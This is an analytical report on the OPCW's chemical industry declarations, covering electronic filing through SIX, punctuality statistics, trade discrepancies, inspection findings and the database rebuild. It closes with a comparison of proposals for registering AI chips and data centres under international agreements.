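There is little direct evidence about security doubts. Governments raised them in the 2012 survey, before SIX existed. Those that use SIX trust it with sensitive material, since about 86 per cent of the documents they have sent are classified. That figure does not cover governments that have not registered, which may include the ones with the strongest doubts. At least 21 governments that had something to declare for 2024 had not registered by April 2026. The OPCW could ask them why, which would be more useful than another survey of existing users.

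## Deadline records: whether declarations arrive on time

The OPCW built SIX mainly to get declarations to The Hague sooner. It publishes filing dates, which can be used to check whether this happened. About three-quarters of the governments that file declarations now meet the deadline. That share is higher than before SIX opened, but most of the increase came a few months too early for SIX to have caused it.

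### The 2007 decision

On 27 November 2007 the Executive Council adopted decision EC-51/DEC.1 on late declarations. It called on all States Parties to file on time and gave those with overdue annual declarations until 30 March 2008 to send them. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2013), the decision also asked any government that expected to miss a deadline to tell the Secretariat "at the earliest possible date" and describe the problem.

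From June 2008 the Secretariat reported to the Council twice a year on late declarations. It also sent every government a reminder letter each January or February. In early 2010 it began meeting with governments that had been more than 30 days late at least twice. The status reports describe no penalties, so the pressure to declare on time comes from reminders, meetings and publicity.

Few governments give the early warning that the Council asked for. Of the 30 that sent all or part of their declaration late in 2012, 15 told the Secretariat about their difficulties. In 2017 only four of 20 did. By the 2026 deadline three had done so (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore), and all three had also been late the year before. A warning does not extend the deadline, which may be why so few governments give one.

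### Filings since 2008

The table covers annual declarations on past activities (ADPAs) and leaves out nil declarations. The OPCW counts a government as on time if at least part of its declaration arrived by the deadline.

| Deadline | On time | Total filed | Share on time | More than 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | – | – | – | 22 |
| March 2009 | – | – | – | 22 |
| March 2010 | – | – | – | 25 |
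| March 2011 | 54 | 82 | 66% | 21 |
| March 2012 | 55 | 88 | 62% | 24 |
| March 2013 | 56 | 86 | 65% | 23 |
| March 2014 | 71 | 92 | 77% | 12 |
| March 2015 | 75 | 90 | 83% | 4 |
| March 2016 | 79 | 93 | 85% | 6 |
| March 2017 | 76 | 92 | 83% | 10 |
| March 2025 | 69 | 90 | 77% | 11 |
| March 2026 | 66 | – | – | – |

Most of the figures for very late filers come from the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2018). The 2025 figure comes from counting the filing dates that the OPCW published in April 2026.

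For 2024, the OPCW reported that 76 of 102 governments (74.5 per cent) were on time, apparently including nil declarations. Counted the same way, 82 of 102 were on time in 2017 and 76 of 101 in 2025. In 2026, 72 governments met the deadline. Punctuality has slipped since 2017 but remains well above its 2011 to 2013 level. This series lacks figures for 2018 to 2023, so it cannot show when the decline began or whether the pandemic contributed.

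The number of governments that declared on time is a better guide than the percentage, because the percentage falls as late declarations come in. Two months after the 2012 deadline, the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2012) put the share at 74 per cent, or 55 of the 74 governments that had declared. By the end of the year it was 55 of 83, and a year later 55 of 88, or 62 per cent.

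This makes the latest year look better than it is. In 2012 the OPCW reported a "significant reduction" in very late filers for the 2011 deadline, to 11, and linked it to its meetings with them. The count later rose to 21, almost the same as in earlier years, because some governments had not yet filed at the time of the first count.

### Days late and months late

In 2025, 21 governments with something to declare missed the deadline.

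| Days late | Governments |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | Belgium, Iraq, Ireland, Jordan, Latvia, Oman, Singapore |
| 16–29 | Denmark, Lithuania, Viet Nam |
| 35–64 | Bahrain, Ecuador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia |
| 99–123 | Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Myanmar, Serbia |
| 233–364 | Kuwait, Turkmenistan |

A delay of a few days has little effect on the Secretariat's work, and a slow diplomatic pouch could easily cause it. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, for example, were each one day late. A slow pouch is much less likely to explain a delay of three months. Governments that were that late probably had trouble collecting the data or had nobody available to do the work.

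Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, 364 days late and one day before its declaration for 2025 was due. Kuwait filed the 2025 declaration on time, so its officials may have prepared both together.

Six of the 11 governments that were more than 30 days late reported only national trade totals and no factories. When these governments are late, the Secretariat loses little information about plants, but it must wait to compare their trade figures with those of their trading partners. Serbia is an exception because it has a Schedule 1 facility, which it declared 113 days late.

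The same governments are often late. Ten governments with something to declare filed in the two months after the 2017 deadline, and six of them were late again in 2025. Of the 21 that filed late in 2025, seven met the 2026 deadline. The other 14 missed it or had nothing to declare.

However, a late declaration can be a sign of progress. The number of very late filers rose from six in 2016 to ten in 2017. The OPCW attributed the rise to its staff having contacted governments about mismatched trade figures, after which some of those governments sent declarations. Without that contact, the Secretariat would have recorded fewer late filers but received less data.

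A declaration can also be filed too early. The OPCW's list dates Uzbekistan's declaration of past activities in 2024 to 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the year ended. Unless the date is a mistake, the declaration could not have contained final figures, but it counts as on time.

### Whether SIX reduced lateness

The largest improvement in the timeliness of annual declarations on past activities (ADPAs) came at the deadline of 31 March 2014, when the number submitted on time rose from 56 to 71. SIX opened on 1 July 2014, so it cannot have caused the increase. The OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2014) credited the Secretariat's reminders, meetings and training, and listed better timeliness as a benefit still expected from SIX.

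The Secretariat's "continuous follow-ups via e-mail and telephone" may have made the difference. The 2014 report describes them, while the reports on 2012 and 2013 do not mention them, and a telephone call about a missing declaration is harder to ignore than a letter addressed to every government. The reminder letters alone are a weak explanation, since the Secretariat had also sent them in 2012 and 2013 without much effect.

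The Secretariat had similar success with initial declarations, which each country must submit once, after joining the Convention. Ten were outstanding in May 2012, and the Secretariat decided to concentrate on them. By the end of 2016 only Tonga's was missing. Kiribati had filed after 15 years and Haiti after eight. Better software had little to do with this, because these countries needed help preparing their declarations more than a faster way to send them.

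EDNA is also unlikely to explain the jump in 2014. The number of governments using it rose by only five that year, while the number declaring on time rose by 15. The OPCW did report a significant improvement in March 2009, four months after EDNA's release, but the regular reports on lateness had also just begun. The number of very late filers stayed at 22. The number declaring on time hardly changed between 2011 and 2013, although about 40 governments were filing electronically by then.

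After SIX opened, the number on time rose further, from 71 to 75 in 2015 and 79 in 2016. SIX may have contributed to this increase. But the number had fallen to 69 by 2025, when more governments were using SIX than in 2016.

The forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites (ADAAs) are better evidence for SIX, because their punctuality improved after it opened.

| ADAA deadline | On time | Total filed | Share on time |
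|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | 36 | 45 | 80% |
| November 2012 | 37 | 45 | 82% |
| November 2013 | 36 | 45 | 80% |
| November 2014 | 38 | 44 | 86% |
| November 2015 | 44 | 46 | 96% |
| November 2016 | 42 | 45 | 93% |
| November 2017 | 43 | 44 | 98% |
| November 2025 | 35 | 37 | 95% |

In autumn 2015, when the share jumped to 96 per cent, 20 governments sent forecasts through SIX, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2016). SIX would plausibly help most with these declarations. The governments that file them have substantial chemical industries and mostly know how to prepare a declaration, so delivery is more likely to delay them. All four of the late filers that gave a reason after the autumn 2013 deadlines blamed logistics.

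The Secretariat's telephone calls could also have caused some of this improvement. Its autumn reminder letters probably contributed little, because the number of ADAAs on time was almost the same in 2012, when the OPCW reported sending a letter in September, and in 2013, when it reported sending none that autumn.

Governments' explanations for late ADAAs and ADPAs cannot settle whether SIX solved the delivery problem, because only four governments gave reasons in 2016 and four in 2017, too few to show a trend. Of the 15 that gave reasons for a late ADPA in 2012, 13 mentioned logistics. In 2017 only one of four did, while two blamed data collection and one blamed legislation. That decline is consistent with SIX having solved the problem for many governments, but in 2016, when SIX was already well established, all four that gave reasons still blamed logistics, according to the OPCW's *Status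 Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2017).

The filing dates set an upper limit on what faster delivery could achieve. Ten governments filed less than a month late in 2025. If faster delivery had made all ten punctual, 79 of 90 governments would have been on time, or 88 per cent instead of 77. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the ten may already use SIX and others may have finished their declarations late.

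Faster delivery may also give officials more time to prepare their declarations. A government that relies on the pouch has to finish well before the deadline, while one with SIX can keep checking figures until the last day. This benefit would not appear in the filing dates.

A proper test would compare governments that use SIX with those that do not. The OPCW publishes each government's filing date and the total number using SIX, but not which governments sent their declarations through it. The OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2015) comes closest to a comparison, saying that 15 governments had used SIX for "timely submission" that spring. If all 15 were on time, so were 60 of the other 75, or 80 per cent.

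Even a gap of 20 points would not prove that SIX helped, because the first governments to join had enough staff to set up encryption keys within months of the launch and were probably punctual already. Governments joined SIX in different years, so the Secretariat could use its own records to compare each government's filing dates before and after it joined with those of governments that had not yet joined. This would take an analyst perhaps a few days, and the OPCW could publish the result without naming any government.

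### The delay built into the yearly cycle

Even a declaration that arrives on time contains old information. If a plant produced a declarable chemical on 1 January 2025, its government did not have to report it until 31 March 2026, 15 months later. For production on 31 December 2025, the delay was three months. If production is spread evenly over the year, the average delay is about nine months.

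Compared with this, electronic delivery saves little time. Even if it led every government to file a week earlier, the average delay would fall by less than 3 per cent. In the worst cases, late filing adds much more than a week to the delay. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 covered activity from as early as January of that year, which the Secretariat learned about almost 27 months later.

Forecasts give the Secretariat some information before the ADPA arrives, and most governments file them on time. For Schedule 1 facilities, 21 of 24 governments met the October 2025 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). But forecasts cover only what governments expect to do, so the Secretariat still has to wait for the ADPA to learn what actually happened.

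Governments do not have to submit forecasts for OCPFs, so a new one that started production in January 2025 could run for 15 months before its government had to declare it to the Secretariat.

Only more frequent declarations would shorten this delay by much. If governments reported every quarter and still had 90 days to prepare, the longest delay would fall from 15 months to six. But National Authorities and companies would have to collect their figures four times a year, and many governments already struggle to do it once a year.

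## Processing records: how the Secretariat checks declarations and what errors it finds

When a declaration reaches The Hague, Secretariat staff load it into their database, look for errors and use it to choose sites for inspection. OPCW documents describe most of these steps but rarely give the time they take or the number of errors staff find. The best public evidence of errors comes from inspections and from comparing exporters' figures with importers'.

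### From receipt to the database

Once the country in the earlier example, with 19 OCPFs and one thiodiglycol plant, has sent its files through SIX, staff decrypt them and register the declaration as an official record. They used to register declarations in a document tracking module of the VIS, the Secretariat's verification database. By 2022 the OPCW was moving those records to a newer document management system, which it planned to link to the VIS.

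Staff can import an electronic declaration into the VIS, but they have to type in the details of a paper one. They have little to type, because electronic filers accounted for about 95 per cent of declared sites in 2021. Nil declarations need no processing. Some electronic files have technical faults. According to the OPCW, staff can fix some of these, but fixing others depends on governments following the format more closely.

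In 2004, staff needed nearly two months to enter and assess the year's declarations. Electronic filing must have saved many hours of typing since then, but the OPCW does not appear to have published a comparable figure or said how long a declaration now takes to become a usable entry in the VIS.

### Questions and corrections

Staff then check whether the declaration is complete and consistent with earlier ones. The OPCW's handbook lists common problems, which gives some idea of what staff find. Some governments declare plants they do not need to declare, and others fail to update their OCPF lists. Some stop reporting a Schedule 2 plant as soon as it drops below the threshold, although they should file nil declarations for it until the look-back period has passed.

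Changes to site codes also cause problems. Each government assigns a code to each plant site and should use the same one every year. If the official gives the thiodiglycol plant a new code, the Secretariat may mistake it for a new site and send inspectors there unnecessarily.

Suppose instead that the official leaves out the amount of thiodiglycol the plant consumed. The Secretariat cannot tell whether the plant is above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, so it asks the government. An Executive Council decision of March 2004 sets the timetable. If the Secretariat sends its request on 1 May, it sends a reminder on 30 June. If there is still no reply by 30 July, it informs the Council before the next regular session, which would probably be in October, six months after the declaration was due.

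The 90-day period for replying to a request starts when the Secretariat tells the government that the request is ready to collect, so an embassy cannot gain time by leaving it uncollected. But the decision only urges governments to reply within that period, and a reply counts even if it just explains how the government plans to find the answer. The Council hears only about questions that affect whether a site is open to inspection. The 90-day period does not cover trade mismatches, which involve a second government.

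To correct a figure, the government sends a replacement page, preferably with the new data underlined. It should also check whether the change affects its national totals. If the correction follows an inspection, the covering letter should give the inspection's code so that staff can close the file.

The OPCW does not appear to publish how many requests for clarification it sends, how quickly governments answer or how many amendments follow. These figures would be the best test of whether EDNA and EDIS reduced errors. In a 2012 flyer, the OPCW promised fewer requests for clarification, and the Secretariat could check this by comparing electronic and paper filers of similar size.

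### How the Secretariat uses the data

The declarations determine which sites inspectors can visit. The Secretariat selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection at random, with a past inspection lowering a site's chance of being selected again. Some sites fall into both categories. Under a method introduced in 2014, an inspection under either category counts for both, so these sites should be selected less often. This works only if the Secretariat can recognise the site in both parts of the declaration, which is another reason to keep site codes consistent.

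Staff also use the data to prepare for inspections. In 2020 the OPCW produced 18 interactive dashboards on declarations and site selection. In 2022 it began using related software to help produce inspection mandates, the instructions for each inspection team.

The declaration forms mark the fields that the Secretariat may share with other governments on request, so an official can tell in advance what other countries could see. The Secretariat also sends governments a yearly verification report. The OPCW's public annual report has a shorter account, which gives totals for errors and mismatches but does not name the governments responsible.

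### Matching exporters' and importers' figures

Suppose country A declares that it exported 40 tonnes of a chemical to country B, while B declares importing only 25 tonnes from A. The 15-tonne gap counts as a transfer discrepancy only if it exceeds the declaration threshold, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). If only one country declares the trade, its figure has to exceed the threshold.

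| Chemical | A declares | B declares | Transfer discrepancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2B, such as thiodiglycol | 40 tonnes | 25 tonnes | Yes: the gap is more than 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3, such as triethanolamine | 40 tonnes | 25 tonnes | No: the gap is less than 30 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 40 tonnes | "<30 tonnes" | Probably not |
| Schedule 3 | 40 tonnes | Nothing | Yes: A's figure is more than 30 tonnes |

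The last row can occur even if B follows the rules. If B imported the chemical only from A, its national total was 25 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so it did not have to declare any imports. The Secretariat would then see 40 tonnes of exports and no imports. If B had declared its 25 tonnes, the gap would have been 15 tonnes, which is too small to count.

The Secretariat sends each government a letter listing the mismatches that involve it. Each mismatch has its own code, so officials can refer to it in emails without naming the other country or the chemical. Under the handbook's procedure, an official first compares the letter with the original declaration and with letters from earlier years. The official then looks for mistakes in adding up the data, checks customs records and asks companies to recheck their figures. If these steps don't resolve the mismatch, the official contacts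 the other government.

Looking at several mismatches together often helps. If B declares an import from a country that reported no export, and a third country declares a similar export to B that B did not report, both declarations may concern the same shipment. One of the governments probably named the wrong trading partner.

### Seven in ten larger transfers do not match

Governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between States Parties for 2023, according to the OPCW. Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those 807 (70 per cent) had discrepancies, involving 89 governments. The Stimson Center reported almost the same rate for 2019, with discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers (71 per cent), involving 92 governments.

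This rate is high, but it reflects the number of discrepancies, not the quantity of chemicals missing. A gap of 2 tonnes in a Schedule 2B chemical and a gap of 5,000 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical each count as one discrepancy. The annual report does not give the size of the mismatches, the chemicals involved or the number that governments later explained.

Governments did much better with Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2023, both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers, although the quantities they reported may not have matched. It is much easier to track 29 transfers than 1,613, and the advance notice required for Schedule 1 transfers probably helped too, because it gives both governments a record from the start. For Schedules 2 and 3, they collect their figures separately after the year ends.

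### Why the figures differ

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains the main causes, with worked examples.

| Cause | Exporter declares | Importer declares |
|---|---|---|
| The exporting country counts mixtures above 10 per cent strength, the importing country only those above 30 per cent | 25.8 tonnes | 21 tonnes |
| The exporting country leaves out companies that each exported less than the threshold | 1.2 tonnes | 2.6 tonnes |
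| The exporting country records 20 tonnes of one chemical as another | 55 tonnes of the first, "<30" of the second | 20 tonnes of the first, 32 of the second |
| The exporting country declares a mixture, the importing country its two ingredients | 58 tonnes of the mixture | 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient, 35.4 of the other |

In the last case, the Secretariat records three discrepancies for a single trade, one for the mixture and one for each ingredient, although the totals agree exactly.

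Simple drafting errors are among the most frequent causes. An official may enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. Some countries use the comma as a decimal point, so "1,500 tonnes" could mean either 1.5 tonnes or 1500 tonnes. Errors also arise when an exporter names a country that the shipment only passed through, or when a government does not know about goods that went through one of its free ports.

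Many mismatches occur even when both governments have declared correctly. A shipment may leave one country in December and arrive in another in January, so the two governments report it in different years. Governments may also count weaker mixtures than the OPCW requires. The Secretariat does not ask for an amendment in either case.

The same 15-tonne gap in thiodiglycol could therefore have different explanations. If A sent 15 of its 40 tonnes at the end of December and they reached B in January, both declarations are correct. The governments explain this on the reply form, and the Secretariat deducts the 15 tonnes from the discrepancies for both years. But if A exported 40 tonnes of a 62.5 per cent solution, the shipment contained only 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol. A declared the weight of the whole mixture by mistake and has to correct its declaration.

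EDNA and EDIS would probably not catch A's mistake. Comparing A's figure with B's reveals a discrepancy but not which country caused it, so someone still has to check the shipping records.

### Remedies tried

The OPCW has been trying to reduce these mismatches since at least 2008, when its members adopted voluntary guidelines to make governments report imports and exports more consistently. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) added an annex on resolving discrepancies and examples of common mistakes. Since 2017 governments have been able to exchange confidential information about discrepancies through SIX, with the Secretariat passing the messages on.

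The reply form described in the 2022 guidance lets a government choose a cause from a list and enter a new figure. For several common errors, the completed form also serves as the amendment, so the government does not have to file one separately. The 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals* lists customs codes for scheduled chemicals, according to the National Authority CWC. This should make it easier to match a declaration to customs records.

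Governments have also discussed the problem in person, at an October 2024 workshop in Spain on resolving discrepancies. According to the OPCW (2025), 28 people attended from 16 countries, which were Western countries and some of their trading partners in Eastern Europe. Having both sides of a trade in the same room is useful, but 16 countries are a small part of the 89 with discrepancies.

Some governments cannot share trade data with another country because their laws protect companies' commercial secrets. They may still be able to give an approximate arrival date or the port of entry. Some have said they will instead ask the company in their country to contact its foreign trading partner, which can then speak to its own government.

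The nearly constant rate suggests that the guidelines of 2008 and 2013 did not solve the problem. It is a poor test of the later remedies, because the workshop and the new customs codes came too late to affect the declarations for 2023. The reply form helps governments explain mismatches after the Secretariat has found them, so it could work well without lowering the number found. The OPCW could show whether the form works by publishing the share of mismatches resolved each year.

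The underlying cause is harder to remove. In 2002 the OPCW's members agreed what trade data governments should report, but let each government decide how to collect it. This spared countries from changing their laws and customs systems, but it also meant that two governments could count the same trade differently.

Britain's method avoids several of the usual errors. The UK government requires companies to report any quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical that they import or export, so the total includes even small shipments. Companies report the concentration of each mixture as well as its weight. Only the direct importer reports an import, so a trader and its customer should not both count the same shipment.

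A careful government can still have many discrepancies. If Britain reports all its imports and the exporting country leaves out its small traders, the two countries' figures will differ even though Britain's are right. The number of discrepancies is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a government's declaration.

### What inspectors find

The aim of an industry inspection is "essentially to verify the accuracy" of the site's declaration, according to UK government guidance (2016). Inspections are therefore the most direct check on the figures that companies and governments supply.

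Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 108 (54 per cent) ended with a recommendation to provide further information in declarations. The OPCW reported "issues requiring further attention" in 11 inspections and no "uncertainties", which appear to be its most serious category of finding.

These results suggest that incomplete declarations are common but serious problems are rare at the sites inspectors visit. The annual report does not specify what information was missing. It could have been a product code or, much more seriously, an entire production line.

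The findings also show that regular updates do not guarantee complete declarations, since a government can repeat the same omission every year. In 2024, governments updated the entries for 99.5 per cent of declarable OCPFs, which suggests that they take the yearly update seriously. However, inspectors asked for fuller declarations in more than half of their industry inspections, and most of those inspections were at OCPFs.

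Because of declaration errors, three of the 137 OCPF inspections took place at plants that were not open to inspection. An OCPF inspection took about eight inspector days on average, so the three may have used about 25. If the same error rate applied to all 4,441 OCPFs listed as open to inspection, about 97 would be on the list by mistake. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the problem probably extends beyond the plants inspected.

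Inspection records can reveal plants that should not be on the list, but they are little help in finding plants that are missing from it, because inspectors do not visit those.

The OPCW addresses incomplete declarations mainly by helping governments individually. It consults with those that have trouble identifying declarable activities or collecting data, and it trains their staff.

### Syria and deliberate omissions

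The errors described so far are mostly honest mistakes or differences in method. Syria's chemical weapons declaration, made under Article III rather than the industry rules, shows by contrast what happens when a government does not want its declaration to be complete.

The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team raised 26 issues with Syria from 2014 onwards. By the end of 2024, the Secretariat considered seven resolved. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that the OPCW had not verified. In November 2018, inspectors also detected a Schedule 2B chemical at a Syrian research centre. They asked about it again six years later but received no new technical information.

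The Syrian government fell in December 2024. In July 2025 the OPCW's Director-General said there was "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead the Secretariat. By then OPCW experts had visited four locations that Syria had declared and five suspected ones. The OPCW has had a continuous presence in Damascus since October 2025 and has obtained further information with the new authorities' help.

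To do this, the Secretariat needed samples, site visits, documents and people willing to talk. It did not rely on finding blank fields or totals that did not add up, and Syria's 20 amendments could have looked like ordinary corrections. Better declaration software can still help indirectly, because staff who spend less time on typing errors have more time for suspicious cases.

A single omission could be a mistake or deliberate, and the government's response is better evidence of which it was. A government that made a mistake can usually explain it and produce the records, while one that is hiding something may change its account only when it faces new evidence.

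### Replacing the Secretariat's own database

All these checks depend on the VIS, which is now old. The Director-General presented the concept in 2005. In 2019 staff concentrated on fixing faults in the part that holds industry declarations, to keep it stable until they could rebuild it. In 2020 the OPCW described the VIS as "an established system" whose main development was complete.

The rebuild began in 2020. Staff documented what the old software did and designed a replacement, and they expected programming to start in the second quarter of 2021. Unforeseen changes in the project's staff prevented that. The OPCW paused the project and planned to recruit replacement staff by the end of 2022. In its 2022 status report, the OPCW warned that the existing industry software "will, with time, become increasingly unstable", but it did not describe any failures or lost data.

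By the end of 2024, the project was about 40 per cent complete, and programmers had developed several core declaration modules covering all three schedules and OCPFs. The OPCW expected programming to continue throughout 2025 and the system to be finished at the end of 2026.

That schedule looks ambitious. If work resumed at the start of 2023, reaching 40 per cent took two years on top of the earlier design work, and the other 60 per cent would have to be completed in the next two. This is possible, since new teams often start slowly, but the project has already missed one starting date. There appears to be no later public figure for its progress, so it is unclear whether the new system will be ready on time.

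Published audits contain little information about the rebuild. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) include the external auditor's report for 2024, whose performance audit covered staffing and pensions. The internal audits and evaluations that year covered contracts, purchasing, education grants and travel, and risk management. When the external auditors began their work, 36 earlier recommendations were outstanding. Nine were about information systems, a category much broader than the VIS.

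The audit found that in 28 of 58 recruitments in 2022, when the VIS project was waiting for new staff, the OPCW asked for a selection panel after the job advertisement had closed. Its rules require the panel to be in place before then. The audit does not link these delays to the VIS, but they may be relevant because slow recruitment is a particular risk for a project that had already stopped once because of changes in its team.

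The OPCW has made more visible progress on security. In 2024 it replaced its Security Critical Network with a new secure environment for its most sensitive information. It also tightened control over administrator accounts, since an administrator may be able to reach data from many governments.

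## Proposals and existing rules for declaring AI computing capacity

Governments file yearly declarations for chemicals but not for AI chips. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several schemes for governments or companies to declare their compute. The European Union collects data on its data centres as part of its energy policy, and the United States for a time required reports on very large training runs.

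### Why researchers want to count chips

Most of these researchers want governments to be able to agree on limits or safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. For example, a government might agree to test its largest models before release, but it has less reason to agree if it cannot check that its rivals do the same.

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips for several months, and chips are easier to account for than the other things AI needs. Electricity has many other uses, while algorithms and data take up very little space, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND.

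Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so many of the chips can be traced through sales. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines they require, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that housed just 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

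Declarations could fill much of that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring because their owners declare them when an agreement takes effect. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for the rest. Declarations also make discoveries more useful, because a government that finds an unfamiliar data centre abroad can check it against the other country's declaration and see whether that country has broken a rule.

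### Secrecy, hidden sites and efficiency

The simplest objection to declarations is that the information is sensitive. Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring who owns chips and declaring what the chips do. Declarations of use would include a company's models, training data and code, which a competitor could exploit. They therefore propose technology that would let a checker run agreed tests without seeing the files. Much of this technology does not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break it.

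A list of sites and owners is less valuable to a competitor, but an enemy could use it to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both superpowers could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and a small country with one large data centre might not be able to. However, the largest data centres are hard to hide and often public knowledge, so declaring them may reveal little.

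Hidden sites are a harder problem. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say a government might be able to hide even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million chips may have no traceable owner.

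A government that wanted to cheat could declare its well-known sites accurately and leave out a secret one. The hidden chips might not need to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large training run together.

Gains in efficiency make both problems worse. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to figures cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips this year, an equally capable one might need about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips but probably not one with 1,100.

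How serious this is depends on the purpose of the declarations. To keep a particular capability out of reach, governments have to lower the threshold every year. If they mainly want to know who is building the most advanced systems, they can raise it, because those systems use more and more chips. Baker and colleagues favour the second purpose. They think a fixed limit will eventually fail, and that watching the most advanced systems would give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

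### Four proposals compared

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote a complete draft treaty. It would ban large training runs and enforce the ban partly through a register of chips. RAND's working paper is a framework that could support many different rules.

The other two proposals would track individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests a chip registry for the United States and its allies, partly to stop chips from reaching prohibited buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide database that would record each chip from the factory onwards.

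| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Governments | Organisations that own or use large clusters | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Probably chip makers, then owners |
| **What they report** | Location, chip type, number, serial numbers where available, connections between chips | Ownership and use of chips | Transfers of each chip | Serial number, owners, transfers, location and declared use |
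| **Threshold** | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Thousands of high-end chips | Any state-of-the-art AI chip | Any high-performance AI chip |
| **When** | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | Not fixed | At each transfer | At manufacture and each transfer |
| **To whom** | A new international technical body | A government body or third party | A registry shared by allies | A new international body |

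Belfield's plan has a separate role for governments, which would share limited totals for the data centres and cloud computing in their territory. These totals would expose less than a list of sites but would be harder for others to check.

An inventory of sites can miss a secret building, and a record of transfers that starts at the factory misses chips sold before it began, unless their owners register them too. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their draft combines a register of existing clusters with monitoring of chip production.

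Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings but rely more on chips, because secret data centres may be difficult to find, while chip production, with few manufacturers, is fairly easy to watch. Most researchers seem to agree that some kind of register is necessary. Koopmanschap and Barten count a register of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they reviewed. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, arguably qualifies too, since its database would also record where chips are in use.

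Several of these ideas go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Shavit's proposals included tracking chips from the factory and rerunning declared training work to check that the declaration was true. Later researchers have added more detail on inspections, deadlines and chip security.

### How the draft treaty's register would work

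Suppose the draft treaty took effect on 1 January 2027 in a country with three separate sites, holding 50,000, 200 and 12 H100s.

1. By 1 May, the government would have to declare the two larger sites and list their chips. It might also have to move the 200 chips to a bigger site, because the treaty aims to gather chips in a manageable number of monitored places.
2. The 12 chips could stay where they were, undeclared, provided that nobody linked them with others to exceed the limit of 16.
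3. The government would have to update the register by 30 July, and at least every 90 days after that.
4. To move 100 chips on 1 September, it would have to give notice by 18 August and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move.

The register includes the connections between chips because fast connections let chips work together on one training run. It does not ask for the owner or the site's power use, though the draft does let inspectors measure power at declared sites. Adding power use to the register would be useful because it would give inspectors a rough check on the number of chips. If a site declared 1,000 H100s but drew 10 megawatts, the government would have to explain what the rest of the electricity was for.

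The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the level of computation that the treaty bans. In about a week, they could reach the much lower level at which monitoring begins. The limit would also spare almost all private individuals.

But such a low limit would be hard to enforce and would soon become out of date. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, less than one H100 would do the work of 16 within three years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues also want to ban some AI research, which would be much more intrusive than a register.

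The draft's deadline also looks unrealistic. It gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but a timetable in its appendix schedules clusters of about 100 chips for day 100 and clusters of about 16 for the second year. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative that would begin with sites of more than 100,000 chips, but point out that it would give governments more time to hide smaller sites.

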